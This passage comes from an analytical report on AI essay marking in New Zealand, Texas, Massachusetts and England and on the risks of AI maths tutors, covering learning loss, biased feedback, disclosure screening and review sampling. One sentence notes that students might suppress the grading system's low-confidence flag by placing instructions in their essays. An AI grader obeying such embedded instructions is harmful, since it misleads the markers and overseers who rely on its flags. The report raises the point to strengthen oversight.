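In a pilot with about 35,000 responses from September 2024, software and human markers agreed on whether the student had passed about 80% of the time. Without routing some responses to a human, around 7,000 would have had a different result from the one a human marker gave. NZQA compares this with agreement between people of 87% when it check-marks end-of-year examinations and 75% when it moderates schools' own marking. Those figures show that human marking wouldn't have given every student the right result either, but they come from different tasks, so they don't show that the software marks this test as well as a person does.

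NZQA introduced the software mainly for speed. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, the software and other changes brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks in 2025. A student who fails can try again at the next event, and an earlier result gives the school more time to help, whereas the pupil in the earlier example of an examination grade lost nothing by waiting for results day. The system for routing scripts to human markers therefore has to save enough time to be worthwhile, as well as catch errors.

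### Two models and a new routing rule

An outside company's model produced the live scores in both 2025 events, while NZQA's own model helped with quality checks in the second. Two official accounts of late 2025 are therefore both right, though they seem to conflict. Dong and Darr write that NZQA's model did no operational marking in the second event, and NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* states that automated scoring has covered all digital writing tests since May 2025. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) confirms that NZQA's model did its first live marking in May 2026.

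In May 2025 the live scores matched human markers' scores exactly on 64.9% of rubric elements, such as accuracy or structure. The figure for May 2026 was 79.6%, but it came from a different model and a differently chosen set of scripts, so it would be wrong to credit the whole increase to a year of improvement in one system.

By 2026 NZQA was sending three groups of scripts to people:

- About 5,500 had a flag for low confidence or a safety concern.
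- About 10,000 had scores near the pass mark.
- Up to 1,000 had especially low or high scores, which are rare and useful for training.

Together these come to about 16,500 scripts, or 30% of the total. NZQA's marking page gives an undated figure of about 40% for human marking near the boundary, so the share has probably varied between events.

In late 2025, markers wasted time on 1,360 blank responses, which made up about a quarter of the low-confidence group. Dong and Darr recommend that software remove these automatically. They also point out that a large language model produces the low-confidence flag, so a student might be able to suppress it by adding instructions to the essay. NZQA had said in 2025 that such instructions did not affect its scoring model, but the model that produces the flag can have different weaknesses.

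### What the 2026 agreement figures measure

In the May 2026 event, 99.8% of the software's scores on individual rubric elements were within one point of the human score, and the average kappa was 0.763. When Dong and Darr added up the four elements for each piece, 40.1% of the software's totals out of 16 matched the human total exactly, 84.5% were within one point, and the kappa was 0.872.

These figures don't estimate the software's accuracy across all scripts, because NZQA chose which ones people would mark. The low-confidence scripts probably lower the agreement rate, as they did in Texas. Choosing scripts near the pass mark also changes the spread of scores, which affects kappa even if the software's accuracy stays the same. More importantly, a human mark replaced the software's result on these scripts whenever the two differed. Students whose scripts were not marked by a person received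 the software's result, and the agreement figures leave them out.

Dong and Darr suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts. NZQA would learn most by drawing it from the scripts that would otherwise go out on the software's score alone, since people already mark the rest. There were about 38,500 of these software-only scripts in 2026. If 1% had the wrong result, about 385 students would be affected. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten wrong results, enough to estimate the error rate at between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. If two people marked each sampled script, NZQA could also tell how often the software caused a disagreement and how often an unusual marker did.

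A sample like this should record whether each student passed or failed, as well as their scores. The review's measures all compare marks, and none gives the share of students whose result would have changed between pass and fail.

The review also suggests that NZQA could send fewer scripts near the pass mark to human markers, or show the markers the software's scores for these scripts. The first suggestion seems much safer. Human marking of this group looks unnecessary because markers agreed with the software without seeing its scores. If they could see the scores, they would probably agree more often, even in a year when the software had become less accurate, and NZQA would lose the independent check it needs to notice the problem. NZQA could save the same hours by narrowing the band around the pass mark and keeping the marking blind.

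In 2026 the software's total for each piece was on average 0.29 points lower than the human total, or about 0.6 points lower over a student's two pieces. Just outside a narrower, symmetrical band, the software is therefore more likely to fail a student whom a human marker would pass than to pass one whom a human marker would fail. If the same difference holds for scripts that nobody re-marked, a narrower band should extend further below the pass mark than above it.

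### Results for different groups of students

Exact agreement in May 2026 was 80.1% for both male and female students, 80.7% for Māori and 79.1% for non-Māori students, and 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. Dong and Darr found that the software added no substantial bias.

The published agreement rates by socio-economic group are less useful. All three are between 70% and 74%, which is impossible if the average for everyone is 79.6%, and they look like figures from late 2025. The review's comparison of average scores is a better guide. On all four questions, students facing more socio-economic barriers scored lower than those facing fewer, and the gap was slightly larger when the software marked than when humans did. The software also put Pacific and Māori students slightly further behind than human markers did on all four questions.

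Each of these differences is tiny. The largest was 0.055 points, apparently on the four-point scale for one rubric element. But if the socio-economic gaps apply to every element, they add up to about 0.4 points out of 32 for students who took the test in its second week. That could matter to a student just below the re-marking band, though it would rarely change a result. Human re-marking near the pass mark should remove most of the effect if the markers don't share the bias.

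### Texas's random sample and rescoring

Texas also has people score some answers without seeing the engine's score, and the human score is final. In spring 2024, about 28% of 9.7 million answers went to people. The main difference from New Zealand is that Texas selected roughly a tenth of all answers at random for human scoring. Texas can therefore compare the engine's accuracy on ordinary answers with its accuracy on doubtful ones.

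According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people mark every answer on the Spanish version of the tests. The engine and people share the marking of the English version, which greatly reduces the number of scorers needed. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state needed fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers that year, compared with about 6,000 the year before.

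The routing in 2024 didn't depend on how close a pupil was to the next performance level. An answer on the border between two score points could be scored with low confidence even if the extra point made no difference to the pupil's level. The Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events* later announced automatic rescoring of essays when a pupil's raw score is within one point of the next level.

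This check covers pupils just below a level, who may move up, but not pupils who reached the level by one point and may not deserve it. That is reasonable if a result that is too low harms a pupil more than one that is too high. But it can raise a school's results slightly even when the engine's errors are equally common in both directions. This matters in Texas, where the state uses the scores to judge schools. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state took over four districts because of low scores.

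Districts and parents can also pay for a human rescore, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about one-third of the Dallas school district's rescored tests received higher scores. This shows that errors remained in results the state had already released, and that a district with money and staff can find more of them than a single parent can. It doesn't show that a third of all Texas scores were too low, because a district has good reason to pick tests whose scores look too low.

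### Ofqual and AI as the only marker

Ofqual's rule in England is stricter and bars AI from being the sole marker. The regulator said that marking needs human judgement, and was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining how AI reached a mark.

Neither New Zealand's system nor Texas's would meet that standard, because software alone marks most of the scripts in both. Better thresholds wouldn't help, because even if 90% of scripts went to people, AI would still be the sole marker for the other 10%. In this respect the rule resembles the earlier objection about pupils' rights.

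An English examination board could still have a person mark every script and use software to flag marks that seem wrong. If an examiner gives an essay 11 and the software predicts 17, a second examiner can mark it without seeing either number. This doesn't reduce the amount of first marking, but it addresses a weakness of ordinary marking, which is that most boards can't afford to have two people mark every script. The first examiner never sees the software's score, so it can't influence their mark.

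The better approach depends partly on how good the human markers are. If the software agrees with a panel of experts more often than a typical examiner does, Ofqual's position may lead to more wrong grades. A defender of that position could reply that an examiner can explain a mark to a pupil who appeals, and that one examiner's mistake affects a few hundred scripts while a software fault can affect every script.

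### Practice scores

Software alone can mark a practice essay on the invented platform with much less risk. There is no pass mark, so one point changes nothing, and a pupil who doubts a score can write another draft. The earlier calculation also supported immediate release.

Even a low-confidence practice score seldom needs a teacher's review. If the essay is too short or mostly copied from the question, the platform can withhold the score and tell the pupil why. For a pupil who wants to improve, that is more useful than the zero Texas would award, and it arrives at once. If the score for a genuine essay is uncertain, the platform can show a range instead of a single mark.

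Practice scores have a different weakness, which routing by confidence won't fix. In New Zealand, the software's marks for content, language and structure rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers. Before rounding, the software's correlations were somewhat lower (0.79 to 0.90) but still well above the human ones. This hardly matters if the marks are only added up to decide who passes, but a pupil who wants to know whether to work on structure or language learns little from three marks that nearly always rise and fall together. A platform with this problem would do better to show one overall score and a written comment.

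Test providers already treat practice and examination scores differently. In the early 2020s, the American testing organisation ETS used only its e-rater software to score essays in paid practice tests for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses. In the official test, a trained person also scored each essay, and a second person was brought in if the human and software scores differed too much. Both tests used the same kind of essay task, so the difference in human marking reflected how the scores would be used.

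### When someone uses a practice score for something else

If a head of department uses practice scores to choose the advanced class, a single point can decide whether a pupil near the cut-off gets in. The case for New Zealand's kind of routing then applies. Without seeing the software's scores, a teacher should re-mark essays from pupils near the cut-off and any others that were hard for the software to score.

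Unlimited retries also become a problem. Suppose the software's errors are independent from one essay to the next and, on a 16-point essay, have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, close to the typical difference from human markers in New Zealand. The best of a pupil's five scores will then be about 1.4 points too high on average, even if the pupil hasn't improved. A pupil who wrote only one essay gets no such advantage. If the pupil changed only a few words between drafts, the errors would be less independent, but some of the unfairness would remain. The school could avoid this by setting one new essay for everyone, on the same day and with a single attempt.

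Booking a test is harder to deal with because the platform may not know the pupil is doing it. Suppose a pupil needs 20 out of 32 on an official writing test and has just scored 21 in practice. If the errors on the two essays are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that a careful marker would have given less than 20. The pupil might pay for the test, fail it and miss an application deadline. A teacher can't review every practice score in case someone is about to book, but the platform can show a likely range of about 19 to 23 and advise pupils to wait until they are comfortably above the score they need.

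A teacher's grade is easier to protect. Near the end of term, a teacher who is short of marks may copy practice scores into the gradebook, which makes them summative and can move the software into the AI Act's high-risk class. The platform can leave practice scores out of its gradebook export by default. If a teacher chooses to include them, the platform can first show the essays without scores and prompt the teacher to mark them. The teacher may then have only one or two essays per pupil to read, instead of every draft since September.

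## Harms that a check of single messages misses

Even correct hints could do substantial harm in total, though each can do so little that it looks safe to release. On the invented figures for the fractions hint, pupils lose 1,000 minutes a day to the 200 wrong hints among 100,000. That total leaves out any harm from correct hints. If pupils lost just 0.6 seconds of learning to each of the other 99,800, those hints would together do about as much damage as the wrong ones, and a tutor checking for errors would approve them all.

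Feedback can do serious harm even when each message is low-stakes. Pupils may let the AI do their thinking, and small biases may build up over a year of comments. Thousands of pupils may receive the same wrong explanation. A pupil working on fractions may reveal abuse or self-harm, which makes a routine conversation urgent. The approval tier determines only whether someone reads each output before the pupil does. A platform therefore also needs limits in the product's design, tests that compare many pupils, and exceptions that override the tier.

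### Correct answers that replace practice

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when pupils lose access to AI help. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They ran the trial at a large Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023, where nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and took a closed-book test on very similar problems.

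The classes differed only in the help pupils had during practice. Some pupils had their textbook and notes. Others had a plain chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4 with the problem and an instruction to tutor the pupil. A third group had GPT-4 with teacher-designed hints. Teachers had given this version the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer small hints and never the full solution.

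| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with teacher-designed hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered test scores by 17%. With teacher-designed hints, practice scores more than doubled, but pupils did no better on the test than those who had only a textbook.

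Most pupils with the plain chatbot asked for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that copying was the main problem. GPT-4 gave the right answer to these problems only 51% of the time, but pupils did not do clearly worse on test questions when the chatbot had made more reasoning errors on the practice versions. Prior review could have prevented harm from wrong answers, but a tutor checking only for mistakes would have approved a correct, complete solution that pupils could copy.

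Practice scores in the trial counted towards final grades, which gave pupils a reason to copy that they wouldn't have in purely formative work. Unlike the plain version, the teacher-designed one both had the right solution and withheld it, so the trial can't show which difference protected pupils.

GPT-4 is also an old model, and a pupil who copied from it got only about half the answers right. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which may make dependence worse because copying gives the right answer more often. Asking pupils would not reveal the problem either, because those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

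### Newer evidence on dependence

Studies of pupils using AI on their own suggest the problem has continued since GPT-4. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The full loss in high-stakes entrance exams appeared only after about two years, so a school that checked for harm after one term could miss much of it.

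Older students seem to be more at risk. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't, using records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. In supervised tests, college students' odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25%, which would lower a 60% chance to about 53%.

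Neither study assigned AI use at random, so other differences could explain some of the losses. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) did assign it at random, in trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved people's work at first, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up.

Barshay compared a more hopeful study with one of an AI tutor built into college course websites. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors with 2,379 students to offer the tutor or not. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online course activities 0.90 standard deviations lower. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or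 solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

Those losses look too large for the tutor to have caused by itself. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of students with access ever used it. If the whole loss came from them, each student's grades would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student below 99% of the class. The tutor might have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors might have differed by chance. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students instead of giving answers. The trial is a reason to test such a tool before adopting it, but it is weak evidence that tutoring messages make students dependent.

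Other trials found gains. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, with 7,200 students in total. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The tools ranged from practice tutors to simulated business meetings, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

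*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to ordinary AI while writing an essay raised undergraduates' scores on a later unaided test. The gains lasted a week for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. A week later, the results were most promising where AI help was part of practice that required pupils to show mastery, though even those gains were only marginally significant.

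These results fit the idea that AI help does harm when it replaces a pupil's effort and can do good when it follows that effort. They don't prove it, because the tools differed in many other ways. But the idea is plausible enough to build into a tutoring platform, which could offer a hint only after an attempt, require another attempt before the next hint, and show the full solution only after several attempts. Pupils who are stuck would lose time under this rule, so it needs a limit. In Eedi's 2025 trial, tutors often had to step in because the AI had kept asking questions for too long.

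Instructing the model not to give away answers too early may not be enough. One instructor in the trial by Li, Bray and colleagues changed the AI's instructions several times, but it "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". For maths, a program could compare each draft with the known answer and block any that reveals it too early. This check takes a fraction of a second and needs no tutor.

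The platform would also have to test pupils without the AI. The fall in test scores with the plain chatbot was about 0.2 standard deviations. A platform would need roughly 400 pupils in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and more if it assigned whole classes. A teacher with thirty pupils can't detect it, even by reading their hints carefully.

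### Comments that change with the pupil's identity

Bias can be just as hard to see in a single message. For *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) at Stanford had four language models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. The models commented on the same essay several times, sometimes with a sentence added to the instructions, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female". The researchers then compared the words in the comments.

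When the instructions described the pupil as Hispanic, the comments focused more on correct English, family and culture. Pupils described as Black got more praise and more references to personal experience, and those described as White got more advice on evidence and argument. Comments for girls more often used phrases such as "I love", while comments for boys focused on the task.

To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each description. They then calculated how much of the feedback consisted of those words, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

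| Description of the pupil | Share of typical words without the description | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |

Some increase was bound to appear because the researchers chose the words from the same comments they then measured. The study also can't show how much this feedback would harm pupils' writing, since no pupils received it. The models tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are now old. A current model might do better, or it might show the same tendency in subtler wording.

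Even so, the Stanford study shows why approving comments one at a time is a poor defence against bias. One comment reminded the pupil to capitalise "I". A teacher would have no reason to reject this correct and useful advice, because the bias shows only when it is compared with the comment about evidence that the pupil might have received instead. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, explains that the differences are hard to notice in one piece of feedback but evident across hundreds of essays. In the study, the patterns became stable only at about 300 essays per description.

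The simplest protection is to limit the data the AI receives. It doesn't need a pupil's race or gender to comment on an essay, so the platform shouldn't send them. The platform should also remove names, although names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Other details are harder to decide about. A pupil who is learning English may benefit from simpler wording, but Tan and colleagues found that labelling a pupil as an English learner shifted comments from ideas towards spelling and grammar. The platform could withhold the label while the AI decides what to comment on, and use it only in a second step that simplifies the language.

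Removing labels doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a model can still infer things about pupils from how they write. So before launch, the company can run several hundred essays through the system with different descriptions of the pupil and compare the results, as the researchers did. This doesn't delay any pupil's feedback. The company should also compare what the comments are about, because a system could use equally friendly words for everyone and still give some pupils less advice on their arguments.

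### One wrong explanation for 50,000 pupils

Suppose that the platform shows a written explanation to everyone who answers 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5, and that the explanation wrongly tells pupils to use 5 as the common denominator. If 50,000 pupils read it and each loses five minutes after later recovery, the total loss is 250,000 minutes, or about 4,167 hours. (These figures are invented, like the others for this platform.)

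The text is no worse than a bad hint to one pupil, but the case for reviewing it is completely different. A tutor can check it before anyone needs it, so no pupil has to wait. If the check takes half a minute and catches 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is

0.5 / (0.8 × 250,000) = 0.00025%,

or one explanation in 400,000, compared with 37.5% for a hint to a single pupil. Even an hour's review would be worthwhile if more than one explanation in about 3,300 were wrong. Shared explanations therefore belong in the prior-review tier, although the hints that an AI writes for individual pupils don't.

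An error can also reach many pupils when the AI writes a new message for each one. The cause might be a supplier's update to the model, or a wrong solution that a teacher entered and the AI uses in every conversation about that question. Bastani and colleagues put each of their 57 practice problems to GPT-4 ten times and found that its error rate varied widely between problems. Pupils working on a problem that GPT-4 often gets wrong would therefore tend to get wrong answers together.

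An average error rate doesn't show this pattern. If one hint in 500 is wrong at random, about 100 of 50,000 pupils get a bad hint each day. If a fault instead affects all 50,000 on one day in 500, the daily average is the same, but on that day whole classes learn the wrong method. Pupils can't correct each other if they have all read the same explanation. However, a teacher is more likely to notice a mistake when thirty pupils make it at once than when only one does.

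Reviewing messages one at a time before they reach pupils handles such a fault badly. A tutor may spot it within minutes, but correcting the message on her screen doesn't help pupils whose messages other tutors review. She needs a way to report the fault, and someone needs the authority to stop that type of hint for everyone.

The company can also release each change to a small group first, so that any new fault reaches fewer pupils. If 500 pupils receive the faulty explanation before anyone discovers it, they lose about 42 hours in total instead of 4,167. The University of Maryland took a similar approach with the AI assistant that Liu and colleagues tested. According to Barshay, the provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

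### Disclosures in a maths conversation

A pupil who is stuck on a question might write that she can't concentrate because her stepfather hit her last night. The AI's earlier hints are fine, but a rule about approving the AI's messages doesn't ensure that anyone reads the pupil's.

Restrictions that make a tutor safer for maths can make its reply worse here. The teacher-designed chatbot in the Turkish trial was instructed not to discuss anything unrelated to the problem. If it had followed that instruction literally, it would have steered the pupil back to her equation. Eedi's tutor keeps to one maths question at a time, so it too needs a separate route for such messages.

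A platform can screen each pupil message before the tutoring model answers. The simplest filter matches listed words, but it will flag an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and miss a pupil who writes "I don't want to go home". A classifier trained on examples, or a second language model, can account for meaning. The platform should give it the whole conversation, because a pupil may disclose abuse a little at a time in messages that each seem harmless alone.

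If the filter finds a possible disclosure, the platform can stop the maths tutoring, show the pre-approved helpline message suggested earlier and send the conversation to the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection. Someone else has to receive alerts at night and during the holidays. Pupils should know beforehand that staff may read what they write, and the AI must never promise to keep a secret.

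Public data on how often tutoring products miss disclosures or raise false alarms is hard to find. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, includes "clear safety and escalation rules" among the conditions under which AI can help students manage their learning. That conclusion is about learning, so schools can't use it to estimate how many worrying messages such rules would catch.

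Schools should ask suppliers for both rates, because a high catch rate alone can be misleading. The filter in the earlier example flagged 1% of messages, or 1,000 a day, and caught nine in ten of the dangerous cases. If 20 messages a day are real disclosures, the filter catches 18, misses two and raises 982 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in fifty is real. If each alert takes two minutes to read, staff spend about 33 hours a day reading them.

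A stricter filter might flag only 200 messages and catch 14 disclosures. It would save about 27 hours of reading a day, but four more pupils a day would go unnoticed. Hardly anyone would accept missing a disclosure to save about 400 minutes of reading, so the platform should accept many false alarms.

False alarms still do harm. If the platform serves 200 schools, each safeguarding lead gets about five alerts a day, but only about one every eleven days is real. People tend to miss rare targets, so some leads may start closing alerts unread. A needless call home can also embarrass a pupil, or endanger them if the parent is the person they fear. The platform can reduce these risks by marking the most urgent alerts and having trained staff read the doubtful ones first, as long as this doesn't delay the urgent ones.

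### Exceptions that override a tier

A suspected disclosure should take a conversation out of its usual tier, whichever that is. Hints normally go out at once, but this exception stops the AI from writing freely and brings in a person. The exception matters just as much for outputs that normally wait for review. If a pupil describes self-harm in an essay on Monday and the teacher doesn't review the AI's comments until Friday, the disclosure could go unnoticed for four days unless the platform screens the essay when the pupil submits it.

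The platform should also make an exception for known faults. For example, once staff confirm that its hints on adding fractions are wrong, it should stop sending them, even though hints belong in the immediate-release tier. Until someone fixes the fault, pupils can have explanations that a teacher has already approved.

Each exception needs a stated trigger, an immediate action and a named person to take over. It also needs a time limit and a second contact, so that someone still responds if the named person is away. The list of exceptions should stay short, because if staff could override the tier for any message that seemed unusual, they would soon be back to reading thousands of ordinary hints.

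### Human tutors and unanswered homework

People who favour wider use of AI tutors can reply that the alternatives also do harm. Nobody approves a human tutor's explanations before a pupil hears them, and a human tutor can make a pupil dependent by solving every hard problem. In the Turkish trial, 62% of the pupils surveyed had private tutoring and 72% got help with their homework, so many of them already relied on others.

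Human tutors don't always teach better than AI tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE admissions test and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. But the students were mostly 18 to 23, and test preparation is poor evidence of whether a thirteen-year-old becomes dependent on an AI tutor over a year.

Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, can give minority pupils too much praise and too little criticism. A school that replaced AI comments with a teacher's might therefore still give pupils biased feedback. The language models may have learned the same habits from human writing.

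Homework without help also has drawbacks. A pupil who is stuck at eight in the evening may practise the wrong method for an hour or give up. Instructors in the trial by Li, Bray and colleagues saw help outside teaching hours as one of the main attractions, and 84% of those interviewed mentioned on-demand support. A pupil who can't get a hint from the school's platform may turn to a general chatbot that will do the whole exercise. The losses Strömberg and colleagues found suggest this could be worse than a carefully limited hint.

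But struggling without an answer can be more useful than it looks. In the Turkish trial, pupils with only a textbook did worst in practice but better on the test than those with the plain chatbot. The textbook group had a teacher in the room and a test at the end of the session, so the result may not hold for a pupil alone at home. Even so, a company can't count every unanswered question as a harm that its product prevents.

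The comparison with human help supports releasing ordinary hints without a tutor's approval, since pupils would often otherwise get worse help or none, but the other limits are still needed. A teacher with a mistaken method or a bias may affect 150 pupils a year, while a platform with the same fault can affect 50,000 in a day. However, the platform is easier to test, because a company can submit the same essay hundreds of times with different descriptions of the pupil and change the system if the comments differ. No school could do this with a teacher.

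## Checks after release and moving a task between tiers

Before a platform stops having tutors approve its hints, it needs other ways to find bad hints and limit the harm they do. The table lists six.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal or fix | How late | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who received a faulty output, and which version of the AI wrote it | Whenever someone looks | Staff have deleted the entry, or it lacks the version |
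| Random sample | Common faults and the overall error rate | Days | It seldom includes a rare failure, and readers overlook some errors |
| Alerts | Dangers that someone described in advance | Seconds, if someone is on duty | False alarms hide real ones, and new dangers trigger nothing |
| Correction or withdrawal | Stops a known fault from reaching more pupils | Minutes to days after discovery | Pupils who saw the output may still believe it |
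| Notice to learners | Tells those pupils what was wrong | After the correction | Pupils don't open it |
| Complaint or appeal | Errors that a pupil, parent or teacher recognises and dislikes | Days to months | Nobody notices the error or has a reason to report it |

### Logs, corrections and notices

The log entry for a hint should include the question, the pupil's answer, the hint, the time, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Without the versions, staff who find one bad hint can't tell which other pupils received hints from the same faulty system. Under the Department for Education's product safety standards for England, *Generative AI*, products should report how often learners ask the AI to do the work for them, which could reveal a dependence on AI that isn't visible in any single message. For outputs reviewed before release, AWS recommends recording who decided, when,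 and what they decided.

Storing chats for a long time is risky because they can contain private disclosures. The Department for Education wants suppliers to store only the minimum data they need for monitoring and safeguarding. But a platform that deletes everything after 30 days can't investigate a complaint in July about a hint from May. A platform could instead keep the AI's messages and a record of who received them for the school year, and delete most of what pupils wrote much sooner.

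Once staff confirm a fault, they have to stop it, fix it and revisit the outputs it has already affected. According to the Austin Chronicle, Texas says that if its essay-scoring engine doesn't match human scores closely enough, the state pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected response.

A tutoring platform can replace a wrong explanation of fractions in a minute, but it could easily forget to tell the 50,000 pupils who have already read it that it was wrong. A useful notice would state the mistake, show the correct method and give the pupil a new question to try. Pupils' answers would show whether the notice worked. The platform should tell teachers too, since many pupils won't open the message and a teacher can correct the method in the next lesson.

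### Complaints, appeals and alerts

In Massachusetts, a teacher found a scoring fault that official checks had apparently missed. The state uses software to score essays in its MCAS school tests. A person also scores 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The teacher noticed in mid-July, after the state had sent preliminary results to schools for checking. One essay had received zero out of seven, and a district official re-marked it as a six.

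If people had read a random 10% of the essays, they would have seen about 140 of the faulty ones. It is unclear why this didn't expose the problem, but possibly 140 bad scores among 75,000 barely change the average agreement between human and software scores. A better check would be for people to investigate every essay where the two scores differ widely. The preliminary release did work, because the state resolved the fault in early August, before families normally receive full reports in the autumn.

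Appeals correct even fewer errors. By late July 2025, districts and parents in Texas had asked for humans to rescore about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed, according to the Longview News-Journal. The state doesn't lower scores on appeal, so appeals can't correct an essay score that the engine set too high. An unsuccessful appeal costs $50, and a Dallas principal thought few parents at his school, where most families have low incomes, would risk the fee. Results arrived weeks after term ended, which left some pupils believing they had failed.

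Appeals can still point to a wider fault. About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring received higher scores, compared with 28% across all grades. Districts choose suspicious tests in every grade, so that selection may not explain such a large gap. When an organisation sees a pattern like this, it should re-mark a random sample from the whole group, including pupils who never appealed. For each appeal, a person who hasn't seen the AI's score should re-mark the work and have the authority to change the result.

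Alerts work faster, but they can overwhelm staff. Gaggle, software that monitors pupils' school accounts, sent a district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, but also credited the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district* reports that about 95% of the first 188 alerts were in a category called "Questionable Content", and that notifications needing no urgent action were intruding on staff's personal time at that stage. These figures don't show how many real dangers the software missed.

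The response to an alert can also do harm. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee who spent a night in a cell after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as intended. A platform should therefore agree with each school on how to respond to alerts before turning them on.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that readers check n randomly chosen hints and find no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of that result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

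(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works well when n is above 30.

Eedi's 2025 trial reported no harmful content in 3,617 AI drafts. The upper bound on the harmful rate is 3/3,617 = 0.083%, or 830 messages in a million. On the invented platform, that would be up to 83 harmful messages a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the sample is too small to establish that.

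Even this bound assumes that someone fully checked every message and that later messages will resemble these. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on reviewing the harms of medical treatments, suggests asking how thoroughly people looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The first question matters because the trial's researchers examined only the drafts that tutors had edited. If readers notice only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). At the 44% catch rate from *EduPanel*, the bound would be about 0.19%.

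The second matters because all 3,617 drafts were for 74 pupils. If the AI fails only with a certain kind of pupil, the relevant sample is 74, and the bound is about 4% of pupils. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups in drug trials. A clean sample of 3,000 hints gives a bound of 0.1% overall, but if only 100 went to pupils learning English, the bound for those pupils is 3%.

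Lower bounds quickly become unaffordable, even if readers never miss a failure and need only 30 seconds per hint.

| Bound on the failure rate | Clean hints needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 25,000 hours |

A platform that reads 1% of its 100,000 daily hints would take 300 days to read 300,000, which is longer than a school year, and switching to a new model during that time would restart the count. If none of the 300,000 were failures, the bound would be one in 100,000, which would still allow for one seriously harmful message every day. A single failure would raise the bound to about one in 63,000.

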